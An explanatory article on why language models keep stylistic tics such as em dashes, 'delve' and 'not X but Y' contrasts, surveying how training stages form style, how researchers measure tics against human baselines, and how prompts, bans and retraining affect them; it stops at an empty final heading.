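# Why language models keep stylistic tics that users and developers try to remove

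## What a stylistic tic is and where a model's style is formed

Large language models are programs that generate text piece by piece, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their assistants on them. The prose of these assistants has recognisable habits. Readers have complained about some of them for years and developers have tried to remove several, yet a number have outlasted many new models. Asked how to start a vegetable garden, an assistant might answer as follows (the answer is invented, and bold type marks the habits):

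> A vegetable garden is a great way to **delve** into seasonal cooking. Start with one small bed **—** two square metres is plenty **—** and plant things you already eat. **It's not about growing everything, it's about growing what you'll use.** Water in the morning and pull weeds while they're small. **Let me know if you'd like a planting calendar!**

"Delve" is a marker word, one that readers have come to associate with chatbots. A pair of em dashes sets off the aside about size. The third sentence is a contrast of the form "not X but Y", and the answer ends with a stock closing, an offer of more help. None of these features is an error, and a gardening columnist could have written the whole paragraph without readers minding.

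In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of research and public discussion, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Before applying the label, they ask for repeated observations across comparable contexts or recurrence within one long conversation. The term *stylistic tic* also covers punctuation, and means a recurrent word, punctuation mark or phrase pattern that the local context does little to call for.

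### Why counting is not enough

Much repetition is harmless. Technical terms have to recur, and Wu and colleagues point out that an explicit transition can clarify an argument and that reassurance can suit a person who has just disclosed something painful. Counts of repeated features therefore need to be compared with a baseline of human prose that has a similar purpose and audience.

Whether a model appears to overuse a stylistic feature can depend on which human texts it is compared with. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in eight published essays and found between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words, with an average of 3.23. Claude Opus 4.6 used about nine per 1,000 in the same study, which is well above the average but about half the highest rate. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, compares how often models use each suspected tell with the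 human rate in the same domain. For six of its sixteen classes of tell, including three of the best known, the median score put models at or below the human rate in every domain where the benchmark scored that class. Em dashes showed the largest excess, but the age of the human texts also complicates this comparison the most, since older digital text may contain few em dashes because of the software people typed it in.

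*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) adds a baseline that doesn't require comparable human text. The paper uses a translation program to translate text into Japanese and back, which produces a paraphrase with roughly the same content in different wording. The differences between the original and the paraphrase are then mostly stylistic, although the program presumably introduces some stylistic patterns of its own.

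Even a perfect baseline cannot distinguish needed uses from unneeded ones, as the second half of the definition requires. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a test for this, using the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". The test first screens out defective uses, such as those that deny something true or attribute a view to someone who does not hold it. It then checks whether the context gives any reason to rule out X, and whether ruling it out settles something still open. For example, the contrast in "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is needed if the user has just reported that a faster CPU did not help. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the context gives no reason for the contrast, and if the answer has already ruled the CPU out, the contrast is redundant. Peng and colleagues call both of these uses "optional", meaning correct but unneeded. The contrast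 in the invented garden answer is also optional, since nobody had proposed growing everything.

Of 307 uses by five commercial models, 52.8% were optional and only 1.3% were defective. The same test classed a third of human uses as optional. The human sample has only 33 uses, too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably, and a language model labeled the model answers before an audit. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the construction as an error, because models mostly use it correctly, though more densely than people do. The context calls for it nearly half the time, so a fix that deleted every instance would also delete those uses.

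Wu and colleagues use two measures to draw this distinction. For a given pattern, *I* is the share of a model's answers that contain it, and *U* is the share that contain at least one use that a judge finds unnecessary or inappropriate. The difference, *I* − *U*, is the share of answers that use the pattern only where it is justified. A pattern counts as a tic only if *U* is high; if *I* is high and *U* is low, it is a favourite construction. Few studies measure *U*, because doing so requires judging every case. Most report a rate, usually occurrences per 1,000 words. A rate well above a matched human baseline is good evidence of a tic, but not proof.

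### From raw text to assistant

Developers train an assistant in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical order: pretraining, a shorter "midtraining", training to handle long documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A stylistic habit can appear or disappear at nearly any of these stages.

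**Pretraining.** Developers train the model to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large corpus of text from the tokens before it. Training raises the sum of log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over the whole corpus. The result is called a base model, the standard term, which is also used in *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test models at this stage. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Words and punctuation marks that are common in the corpus become likely in its output, and developers can make them rarer by filtering the corpus or changing its mix. A model that learned this task perfectly would use em dashes about as often as the writers it learned from. If an assistant uses them far more often, either a later stage raised the rate or the assistant is drawing on a part of the corpus where dashes are common. Midtraining, which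 uses a smaller and often specialised body of text, is one stage that can give such a part more weight.

**Supervised fine-tuning** still trains the model to imitate text, but the text now consists of example answers to users' requests. People write some of these examples, and other models generate many of them. The model learns the style of the examples along with their content, so if most examples end with an offer of further help, most of its answers will too. Developers can address a tic at this stage by editing the examples or removing some.

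Supervised fine-tuning may matter more than its modest size suggests. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and found that their answers clustered on the same few words. In three open training pipelines, supervised fine-tuning moved models towards these common answers more than any other stage did, and later stages changed little. A choice of tree is not a stylistic tic, so this is evidence by analogy, but it shows that models can acquire a shared default before preference training begins.

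**Preference learning.** Developers train the assistant using comparisons between answers. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes how human raters repeatedly pick the better of two outputs. Models can also do this job. In one common method, developers fit a reward model to these choices so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer the raters picked. The assistant then generates trial answers (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

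If raters slightly prefer a word over many comparisons, the model can develop a strong habit of using it. According to the Reuters Institute, the linguist Tom Juzek and his co-author Zina Ward, both of Florida State University, suspect that this happened with the words ChatGPT overuses. Developers can counter this by instructing raters differently, correcting the reward model or penalising the habit.

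*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of methods, describes preference learning as reweighting behaviour that an earlier stage has already made possible. A phrase that never appears in a rollout, a response sampled during training, cannot earn a score. Most tics therefore probably have two causes, one that made the habit available and one that made it common. Freeburg's small comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with this, although in that case the available habit became rarer. The base model wrote about one em dash in 2,000 words, and the fine-tuned assistant wrote none.

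**Reuse of model-written answers.** Rollouts are easy to produce and often good, so developers put them back into training as example answers. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's account of why its models kept mentioning goblins, describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain a particular word, the word spreads through the rollouts, and fine-tuning on those rollouts makes it more frequent still. Earlier models can also supply text for the main corpus. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 lists synthetic data from other models in the training mix. Filtering can break the loop if developers know which word to filter.

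**Deployment.** After training, the company places a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before each conversation. The prompt does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts on his weblog, noted in September 2026 that Anthropic had added a line telling Claude to keep its responses focused and brief. OpenAI used the prompt for its coding tool Codex to forbid talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. A prompt can also introduce a habit. Willison found a skateboarding axolotl in an example inside Claude's prompt and wondered whether it would make Claude slightly more inclined towards axolotls.

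*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most models are released without intermediate checkpoints, the copies saved between training stages, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which stage changed a model's style. Much of the stage-by-stage evidence comes from a few open model families, whose training recipes may differ from those of the most widely used assistants.

### What counts as a release, and what it inherits

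Counting the releases a tic has survived requires a definition of a release, and product names are unreliable for this purpose. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ in their safeguards, so treating them as two releases would count one model twice. A single name can also cover different versions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version of GPT‑5.6 Sol for chat users with tighter formatting and less surplus detail. The company kept the name and did not change the version used in its Work and Codex products. Xiaomi also kept the name MiMo-V2.6-Pro when it replaced that model three days after launch. The safest unit is a dated set of weights, recorded with its system prompt, because a new prompt can change an old model's style overnight. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable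 5.1 System Prompt*, treats successive prompts as a record of how the underlying models change.

A new release seldom starts from nothing, and the most direct thing it can inherit is an earlier model's weights. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers further trained one base model in three separate ways: for explicit reasoning, for conversation, and with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. Any habit in the base model was present at the start of all three.

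Data can carry a habit between models that share no weights. GPT‑5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the source of the goblin habit, and the company later discovered many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in its fine-tuning data. Graders can also carry a habit over, in a way that is harder to notice. If a developer keeps last year's reward model, or the same instructions for raters, the new model is trained toward the same preferences as the old one, even with new data and new weights. Staff also decide which personality to aim for, which complaints to spend engineering time on, and which examples look like good writing. These choices may not be recorded in any file, and they can persist for as long as the same people make them.

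Parikh found slight evidence of such inheritance. Models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies predict, but the effect appears only when he pools whole families, not in any single pair of models. The result also doesn't distinguish between shared weights, shared data and shared taste as the cause.

The companies behind the leading commercial models disclose little that would settle the matter. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies, which suggests that no earlier model on the market served as its starting point. Other models could still have influenced it through training data or graders, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item in The Batch newsletter, reports that the training data did include output from other models. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment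 of the summary, criticizes Anthropic for describing its training data only at a high level.

Suppose readers object to "it's not X, it's Y" and the next several releases keep using it. Training may produce the habit afresh each time from whatever text and methods the developers use, even if nothing rewards it (attraction). Raters and reward models may still score answers with the contrast above answers without it, so that training keeps reinforcing it (selection). Or nobody may have acted on the habit, and each model simply inherited it from the old weights or examples (inertia). Some habits do disappear. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found that "delve" and several other marker words surged and then declined, apparently as newer models stopped producing them. Each tic therefore has to be examined separately to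 find out which explanation applies.

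## Which tics lasted, which faded and which replaced them

### Em dashes

Researchers and hobbyists have counted em dashes more often than any other tic, and the counts differ sharply between developers. In early 2026, Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, using default settings and no system prompt. The models wrote about 240,000 words, half of them after being told to avoid formatting. Without that instruction, GPT-4o used 4.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 10.62, GPT-5.4 used 1.43 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09. Two Llama models from Meta used none, and they were the only models outside the wide range that Freeburg found in human essays.

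OpenAI's models came to use dashes heavily and then largely stopped, while Anthropic's kept using them. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both older than Opus 4.6, used 7.51 and 8.29 per 1,000 words. These figures are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. When Freeburg retested four of the models, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.75 instead of 1.43, a difference of about seven dashes in a run of roughly 10,000 words. A twofold difference between two low rates therefore means little, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is too large to be explained by chance.

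A smaller test shows how much the result depends on the prompt. For *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers sent five prompts to 27 models on Amazon's cloud service, asking for paragraphs of about 100 words in a conversational tone. His results match Freeburg's in two respects. None of the eight Llama models wrote an em dash, and the Claude models from version 4.5 onward wrote 10 to 13 per 1,000 words. But Claude Opus 4.1 also wrote no em dashes, and used the shorter en dash five times in its five answers. Claude Sonnet 4 similarly preferred en dashes, although Freeburg had counted 8.29 em dashes per 1,000 words in that model's output.

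The switch is unlikely to be due to chance. At Freeburg's rate for Sonnet 4, five short answers, or about 500 words, would contain about four em dashes, and would contain none only about 2% of the time. More probably, the shorter and chattier task, or a different setting for randomness, changed which dash the models used. Opus 4.1 wrote five en dashes in roughly 500 words, or about ten per 1,000, so it may have interrupted sentences with dashes as often as ever. A count of em dashes alone would have missed this. Longer answers also raised the em dash rate, which reached 14.03 for GPT-4.1 and 12.91 for Claude Opus 4.6 when Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays.

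The largest comparison is *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), from the marketing agency Graphite. In September 2026 it compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers. Two weeks later, an update to *AI Tells* (Graphite, 2026) added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015, or one dash in about 67,000 words, which is so low that it is itself unlike human writing.

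Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, counted dashes in chat replies instead of articles. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports that Arena found 15.2 per 1,000 words for Opus 5, about five times the model's rate in articles, and 0.8 for Opus 5.5. Although the rates from the two tests are not comparable, the percentage drops are, at 99% for articles and 95% for chat replies.

| Model | Kind of text | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Count by |
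|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | essays | 4.12 | Freeburg |
| GPT-4.1 | essays | 10.62 | Freeburg |
| GPT-5.4 | essays | 1.43 | Freeburg |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | essays | 8.29 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | essays | 9.09 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 5 | web articles | 2.92 | Graphite |
| Claude Opus 5 | chat replies | 15.2 | Arena |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | web articles | 0.015 | Graphite |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | chat replies | 0.8 | Arena |
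| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | essays | 0 | Freeburg |
| Human writers | essays | 3.23 | Freeburg |

Whether a model overuses em dashes depends partly on which human writing it is compared with. An analysis by The Economist, which Gruber (2026) quoted in August, found that only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers, while Druck found that Opus 5 used about as many as the human writers in his sample. Both analyses found that the dash had by then become mainly a Claude habit. A month later, it had largely gone from Opus 5.5 as well.

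Opus 5.5 seems to have used full stops where Opus 5 used dashes. In Arena's counts, semicolons also fell, from 6.10 to 1.64 per 1,000 words, and the average sentence shortened from 12.14 words to 10.03. That adds about 17 sentence endings per 1,000 words, close to the 19 or so dashes and semicolons that disappeared. The similar numbers only suggest a substitution, because dashes often come in pairs and the two models were probably answering different questions.

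Other changes replace one punctuation mark with another but keep the habit. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a developer's analysis of his own saved conversations, found that Opus 5 writes double hyphens in code comments where earlier Claude models wrote em dashes. In one session he had switched from the Claude model Fable to Opus 5 halfway through and changed nothing else. Graphite counts double hyphens as em dashes, so this swap shouldn't explain the later fall in its count.

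Models differ in how they space their dashes. In a small test, *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its em dashes, while GPT-4.1 left them out around 52 of its 58. General exposure to human prose would not obviously produce such consistent and opposite conventions. It also doesn't make the em dash unavoidable, since Llama models do without it and Claude nearly lost it in one release. Em dashes can appear just as quickly. Chambers found none in Palmyra X4, a model from the company Writer, and about 22 per 1,000 words in its successor, X5.

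### "Delve" in models and in published text

"Delve" is the standard example of a tic that came and went. Much of the evidence comes from text that people published, such as the conference papers in which the word surged and then declined. Published text is an indirect measure of a model's habits, because people decide how much model-written prose to use and what to cut from it. A rough formula separates the causes. Let *s* be the share of published text that models drafted, *h* the rate at which people use a word in their own writing, *m* the rate at which models use it, and *e* the share of the models' uses that authors edit out. The published rate is then about

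(1 − *s*)*h* + *s* · *m* · (1 − *e*).

This number falls if developers train models to use "delve" less, which lowers *m*, or if authors learn that the word makes readers suspicious and delete it, which raises *e*. Both changes would produce the same curve in a collection of papers or abstracts. The published rate can also hold steady while the models change, for instance if *m* halves while *s* doubles.

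Counts of unedited model output avoid this problem, and they show that the models did change. Druck found that in unedited articles, GPT-6 Astra used a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than human writers did in articles too old for ChatGPT to have influenced. The group as a whole has clearly faded from this model's prose, though a single word in it could still be unusually common.

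People have probably changed how they write too, though the evidence is anecdotal. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who paused to explain that a person had put the em dash on a slide. If people avoid words and punctuation they associate with chatbots, then *h* falls along with *m*, and a human baseline from before 2022 becomes a poorer guide to current human writing.

The rate of em dashes in published essays is a poor guide to how often the newest models use them. Brewster (2026) counted em dashes in 1,276 essays from 143 publications on the newsletter platform Substack. The average rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in the first months of 2026, when GPT-5.4 was already using very few. Greater use of AI could produce that rise, but only if writers relied on it heavily. If people wrote one dash per 1,000 words and models wrote nine, models would have to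 draft about half the text, with no editing, to bring the average to five. Some writers may also have started using more dashes themselves, and the mix of essays may have changed.

### "Not X, but Y"

The "it's not X, it's Y" construction has lasted better than "delve". According to Vesti.bg's *Малката фраза, която издава ИИ и която хората вече копират*, the journalist Will Oremus wrote in The Atlantic that other well-known giveaways had come and gone as companies refined their models, while this one showed no sign of fading. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text, estimates that "not just X, but Y" sentences are three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. One of its co-founders told Oremus that all the major chatbots use the construction to some degree. A product manager for model behaviour at OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT uses it too often.

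Oremus also cites a count by the magazine Barron's, which found that the construction became more than four times as common in corporate communications between 2023 and 2025. Like any count of published text, this one doesn't show whether the models changed. Companies may have drafted more of their announcements with AI while the models kept using the construction at the same rate.

Counts of model output support the claim that the contrast has survived, although its wording keeps changing. Druck measured a group of corrective phrases that includes "rather than" and "not just", and found them 12 times as often in GPT-6 Astra's articles as in human ones. Claude Opus 5 used a comparison of degree, "less like a … and more like", about 105 times as often as people did. Graphite found that Opus 5.5 used "is more than a … it" at 98 times the human rate and "rather than simply" at 32 times.

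Searching these articles only for the literal string "it's not X, it's Y" could miss most of the sentences that raise a description in order to replace or outdo it, because they do so in other words. A habit can therefore persist as a particular wording that models keep using at a high rate, as Claude did with the em dash until Opus 5.5, or as a move that models keep making, whatever words they use.

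The second claim is harder to test, because someone has to decide which wordings belong together. "Rather than" is an ordinary phrase that a writer comparing two products often needs, and a broad enough category will make almost any habit look permanent. The multiples of the human rate show that the models overuse these wordings, but not how often a reader would meet one, since a pattern that people almost never use can reach 100 times the human rate and still be rare.

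### "Load-bearing", "genuinely" and invented labels

By the summer of 2026 readers were complaining about a different vocabulary, mostly in Claude's writing. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows the model's users, reported on 20 August that three discussion threads in 24 hours had criticised Opus 5's prose as hard to read. Another user parodied the style in the title of a popular post, asking whether something could be "the smoking gun that makes Opus less load-bearing". Programmers use "load-bearing" to describe, roughly, a part that other things depend on.

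People have started using the new phrases themselves. In Mint's *Now we're all starting to talk like AI chatbots too*, a founder of a San Francisco startup says his office keeps a tally of colleagues who talk like a chatbot. "Genuinely", "load-bearing" and "smoking gun" all count, as do hyphenated compounds that no one would normally use. In *On not becoming a cyborg* (2026), a developer says he caught himself writing "load-bearing" in a blog post and couldn't find a phrase he liked better. He gives "belt-and-suspenders" and "earns its keep" as other examples. He reads the output of coding agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) all day at work, and compares the effect to picking up an accent.

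Complaints show which phrases readers notice, but not how often models use them. Graphite counted uses of "is genuinely" and found that Opus 5 used it 26 times as often as the next model, Opus 5.5. The drop came within about a month of the complaints about Opus 5's prose.

The odd compounds are harder to count. A model makes up a label such as "retry-storm guard" (an invented example) for one problem in one project and may never use it again, so no single label becomes frequent enough to appear on a list of overused phrases. Graphite's published comparison, for instance, includes only terms that appear in 250 or more of the roughly 10,000 articles from at least one source. Measuring this habit would require counting the form itself, for example the number of newly coined noun compounds per 1,000 words. Without such a count, the evidence for the habit is readers' impressions.

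The programmer Louis Abraham measured the spread of the new vocabulary in GitHub pull request descriptions, which accompany proposed changes to code. He sorted the descriptions into eight ways of writing according to the words they contain. One of the eight made up 1.0% of the collection at the start of 2025 and 45% by the middle of 2026, according to his notes, quoted in Gruber (2026).

Gruber reads this as a sign of how repetitive Claude's word choice is. That is a reasonable guess about the source, but the method groups descriptions by vocabulary alone and doesn't record who or what wrote them. The rise also reflects changes in both how models write and how much they write. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks public pull requests that carry a coding agent's mark, found such a mark on 32.5% of its sample up to 27 September 2026. In the latest week it lists, Anthropic's coding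 tool, Claude Code, opened more than four times as many marked pull requests as OpenAI's Codex. Agents' vocabulary would have spread as they took over more of the work, even if the way they wrote had not changed.

The two shares come from different samples, so we shouldn't expect them to match exactly, but 45% is more than 32.5%, so agents with a visible mark may not account for the whole group. People paste model-written descriptions without any mark, some have started to write this way themselves, and the group may include ordinary technical prose that happens to use similar words. Abraham's figures show that one style has come to dominate this kind of writing, but not that any model became more likely to use it over time.

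### Replacement and turnover

Graphite's lists of tells give a rough measure of how fast models' habits change. Graphite defines a tell as a word, phrase or gapped pattern that occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in human ones and is common enough to count reliably. Claude Opus 4 had 3,746 tells, Opus 4.6 had 3,059, Opus 5 had 2,666 and Opus 5.5 had 2,548. GPT-6 Astra had around 3,700, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

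The totals change slowly, but the individual tells change fast. Druck found that Sol and Astra shared only 45% of the tells on their combined list. If the two models' lists are about equally long, 62% of each model's tells also appear on the other's, so more than a third of Sol's tells are missing from Astra's list and about as many new ones replaced them. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

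The method exaggerates the turnover somewhat. A phrase that drops from 2.1 to 1.9 times the human rate leaves the list, although no reader would notice the difference. One habit can also account for several entries. Opus 5.5's tells include "this matters", at 116 times the human rate, along with "why … matters" and "matters most", which are all ways of saying that something is important. The totals suggest that many small differences from human prose remain, but they are a poor count of separate habits.

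Some new tics plausibly replaced old ones, since a full stop can serve the same purpose as a dash, and "rather than simply" the same purpose as "not just". Not every new tic replaces an old one, though. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and Franzen reports that "is especially helpful" became twelve times as common, but neither phrase adds emphasis as "is genuinely" does. Arena also counted a sharp rise in words of caution such as "perhaps" and "probably" in the same model, according to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins "comme une IA"*. These habits arrived in the release in which the dash disappeared, but removing dashes didn't necessarily produce them, because any two models with different training will have somewhat different favourite phrases.

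Broader measures avoid the choice of particular phrases. Graphite compares each model's whole vocabulary with that of the human articles, using a quantity that Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* identifies as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* give the relative frequency of every word in the two collections and *M* is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*).

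It is zero when every word is equally common in both collections, and it grows as the word frequencies differ. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had largely lost the em dash and the best-known tic words, but its vocabulary was still further from human vocabulary than that of either Claude model.

The divergence fell by 19% between the two Claude models, while the number of tells fell by only 4%. These results are compatible because the divergence compares single words and depends mostly on common ones. "This" and "matters" are both common, so a model can greatly overuse the phrase "this matters" without changing the divergence much.

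Graphite also scored articles for mannered prose, Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement. On a scale from 0 to 100, human articles averaged 6.65, Astra's 7.91, Opus 5's 16.75 and Opus 5.5's 10.57. Opus 5's score was 19% higher than Opus 4's, so this habit grew over several Claude versions while the list of tells shortened. The score then fell by 37% with the release of Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5 did the scoring, and a model may judge its own kind of prose differently from a human reader. But the evaluation was blind, and Opus 5 gave its own articles the worst score of the four.

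The best-known tics have generally faded faster than the rest. Between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, the number of tells fell by about a third. Over the same period, 11 familiar features, including stock endings and words such as "delve", became 53% less effective at distinguishing Claude's articles from human ones. Druck suspects that developers test for particular tells and try to remove them, although he can't tell from his data which training decisions caused the changes.

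## How complaints, prohibitions and fixes act on a model

A user who is tired of em dashes can ask a chatbot to stop using them. A developer can put the same request in a system prompt, block the character while the model generates text, or train the next model differently. These measures differ mainly in whether they change the model's weights. Instructions and blocks leave the weights as they were, so the habit returns when the instruction or block is removed. Fine-tuning, data filtering and changes to the reward alter the weights, but few people outside the company that develops a commercial model can use these methods on it, and each new model may need the work again.

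### Instructions from users

An instruction is more text for a language model to continue from. While it stays in the conversation, it makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. The size of this effect varies greatly between models. Freeburg asked four models for essays with no restriction, with a ban on Markdown (the simple markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type), and with a ban on both Markdown and em dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

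| Condition | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown, no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both used many dashes when no instruction restricted them. The explicit ban eliminated dashes in Opus's essays but left GPT-4.1 with a third of its dashes, still more than the average in Freeburg's human essays. In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 kept half of them (6.97 out of 14.03), so the ban seems to weaken as an answer gets longer. GPT-4.1 did follow other formatting instructions, since its headings, bullets and bold type disappeared completely. Opus almost stopped using dashes when the instruction mentioned only Markdown, so a prohibition can also reduce a habit it doesn't mention.

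Whether a model obeys an explicit ban on dashes is mainly evidence of how well it follows instructions, though Freeburg attributes the dashes that survive a ban to a structural tendency strong enough to override the instruction. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the developers of the next model start from the same place whether or not the ban worked. Opus 4.6 obeyed the ban perfectly, yet Opus 5 still used dashes heavily in chat. GPT-4.1 disobeyed it, but GPT-5.4 had largely lost the habit. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if habits that resist a ban were more likely to last.

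The most widely reported fix for the em dash made ChatGPT better at following instructions to avoid it. ChatGPT used to ignore such requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that it would now comply if users put the ban in their custom instructions, saved text that applies to all their conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters* adds that the same request typed into a chat might not work. OpenAI's own confirmation, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, also limited the improvement to custom instructions.

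ChatGPT's default style stayed the same, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* pointed out. Altman's announcement followed the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had promoted as better at following instructions, and some users replied that they were still getting dashes. OpenAI also had ChatGPT write an apology for "ruining the em dash", and the apology contained an em dash. Gizmodo suspected that the company still couldn't solve the problem for everyone at once. Within a few months, however, GPT-5.4 was using very few dashes without any instruction, so OpenAI could evidently reduce dashes by default too.

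"Not X, but Y" is harder to forbid because it has no single character or word to avoid. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tested three sizes of Claude on 72 Italian texts, half of them written with an added instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. With the instruction, the rate fell by 72% in speeches, 70% in argumentative essays and 48% in promotional copy, although the last result could easily be chance. Boggia notes that the rates for speeches and essays fell to roughly those of human Italian, but these rates are averages across the models. The two larger models' rates fell to zero, so they also lost any uses that the context called for, while the smallest model's rate only halved.

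Other prohibitions lead a model to swap one favourite for another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied the names that 20 models gave to characters in 44,782 stories. Names are more a matter of content than style, but they are easy to count. On average, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had about a 7% chance of sharing a name. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not lower that chance. Giving each model a list of its own 20 most common names to avoid did lower it, but new favourites appeared, such as Hemlock, which Gemma, an open model from Google, gave to 44 characters.

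Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because suppressing some names makes others more common. The displacement was only partial. With the list in place, the chance of a shared name was under 2%, although most of the remaining repetition came from new favourites. The ban also reduced the share of characters in the English stories with names found in official records from 52% to 20%. It worked better to have the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. This reduced repetition by 89% without forbidding any names.

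Some habits may be too general for any list to cover. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), neither telling models what to avoid nor changing the randomness of their output did much to vary their plots. A user on OpenAI's developer forum described a similar problem in *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior*. Characters in GPT-5.6's fiction kept seizing on the exact wording of the previous line to correct or reinterpret it. The user wrote a prompt that described both this habit and its usual phrasings. The habit became rarer but kept returning in new wordings, whereas GPT-5.2's dialogue changed much more with the same prompt. The test had only one main answer per condition, and the user knew which model had written each one.

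### Instructions from developers

A system prompt works the same way as a user's instruction but reaches everyone who uses the product. It is also a company's fastest remedy, because it needs no training. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes several lines in Claude's prompts as "hotfixes". The prompt for Claude 3.7 included one against hackneyed imagery in poems. The prompt for Claude 4 dropped that line and added one against opening an answer by praising the question. O'Reilly argues that later training had almost certainly replaced the older fixes, because Claude 4 no longer fell for a trick question that an earlier line had covered. That is reasonable evidence for the trick-question line but not for the one about poems.

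These fixes apply only where the company adds the prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompts for its website and mobile apps do not apply to its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The same model can therefore have a habit in one product and not in another. Freeburg used no system prompts, so those counts are closer to the tendencies in the weights than counts from a chat app would be. OpenAI's instruction against creature words in Codex suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, and the company also published a command that launches the tool without the instruction for users who want the creature words back.

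Developers who build on a model have to write such lines themselves. OpenAI's guide for these developers, *Using GPT-6*, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It describes Astra as better at following instructions than OpenAI's earlier models and offers a prompt for reducing stock phrases. The prompt forbids "delve", "genuinely", "This isn't about X. It's about Y." and invented compound labels such as "exact-head checks".

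The list is not a reliable guide to Astra's habits. In Graphite's web articles, Astra used the group of tells that includes "delve" less often than human writers did. Astra may use "delve" more in other kinds of text, or OpenAI may have kept it on the list because readers dislike it so much. Forbidding a notorious word takes a developer almost no effort, so the word can stay on such lists long after the model has stopped overusing it.

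OpenAI treats contrasts more carefully. Its suggested prompt rules out contrasts that introduce an alternative nobody asked about. Peng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between needed and unneeded uses, but the model may not be able to apply it while writing.

### Blocking text during generation

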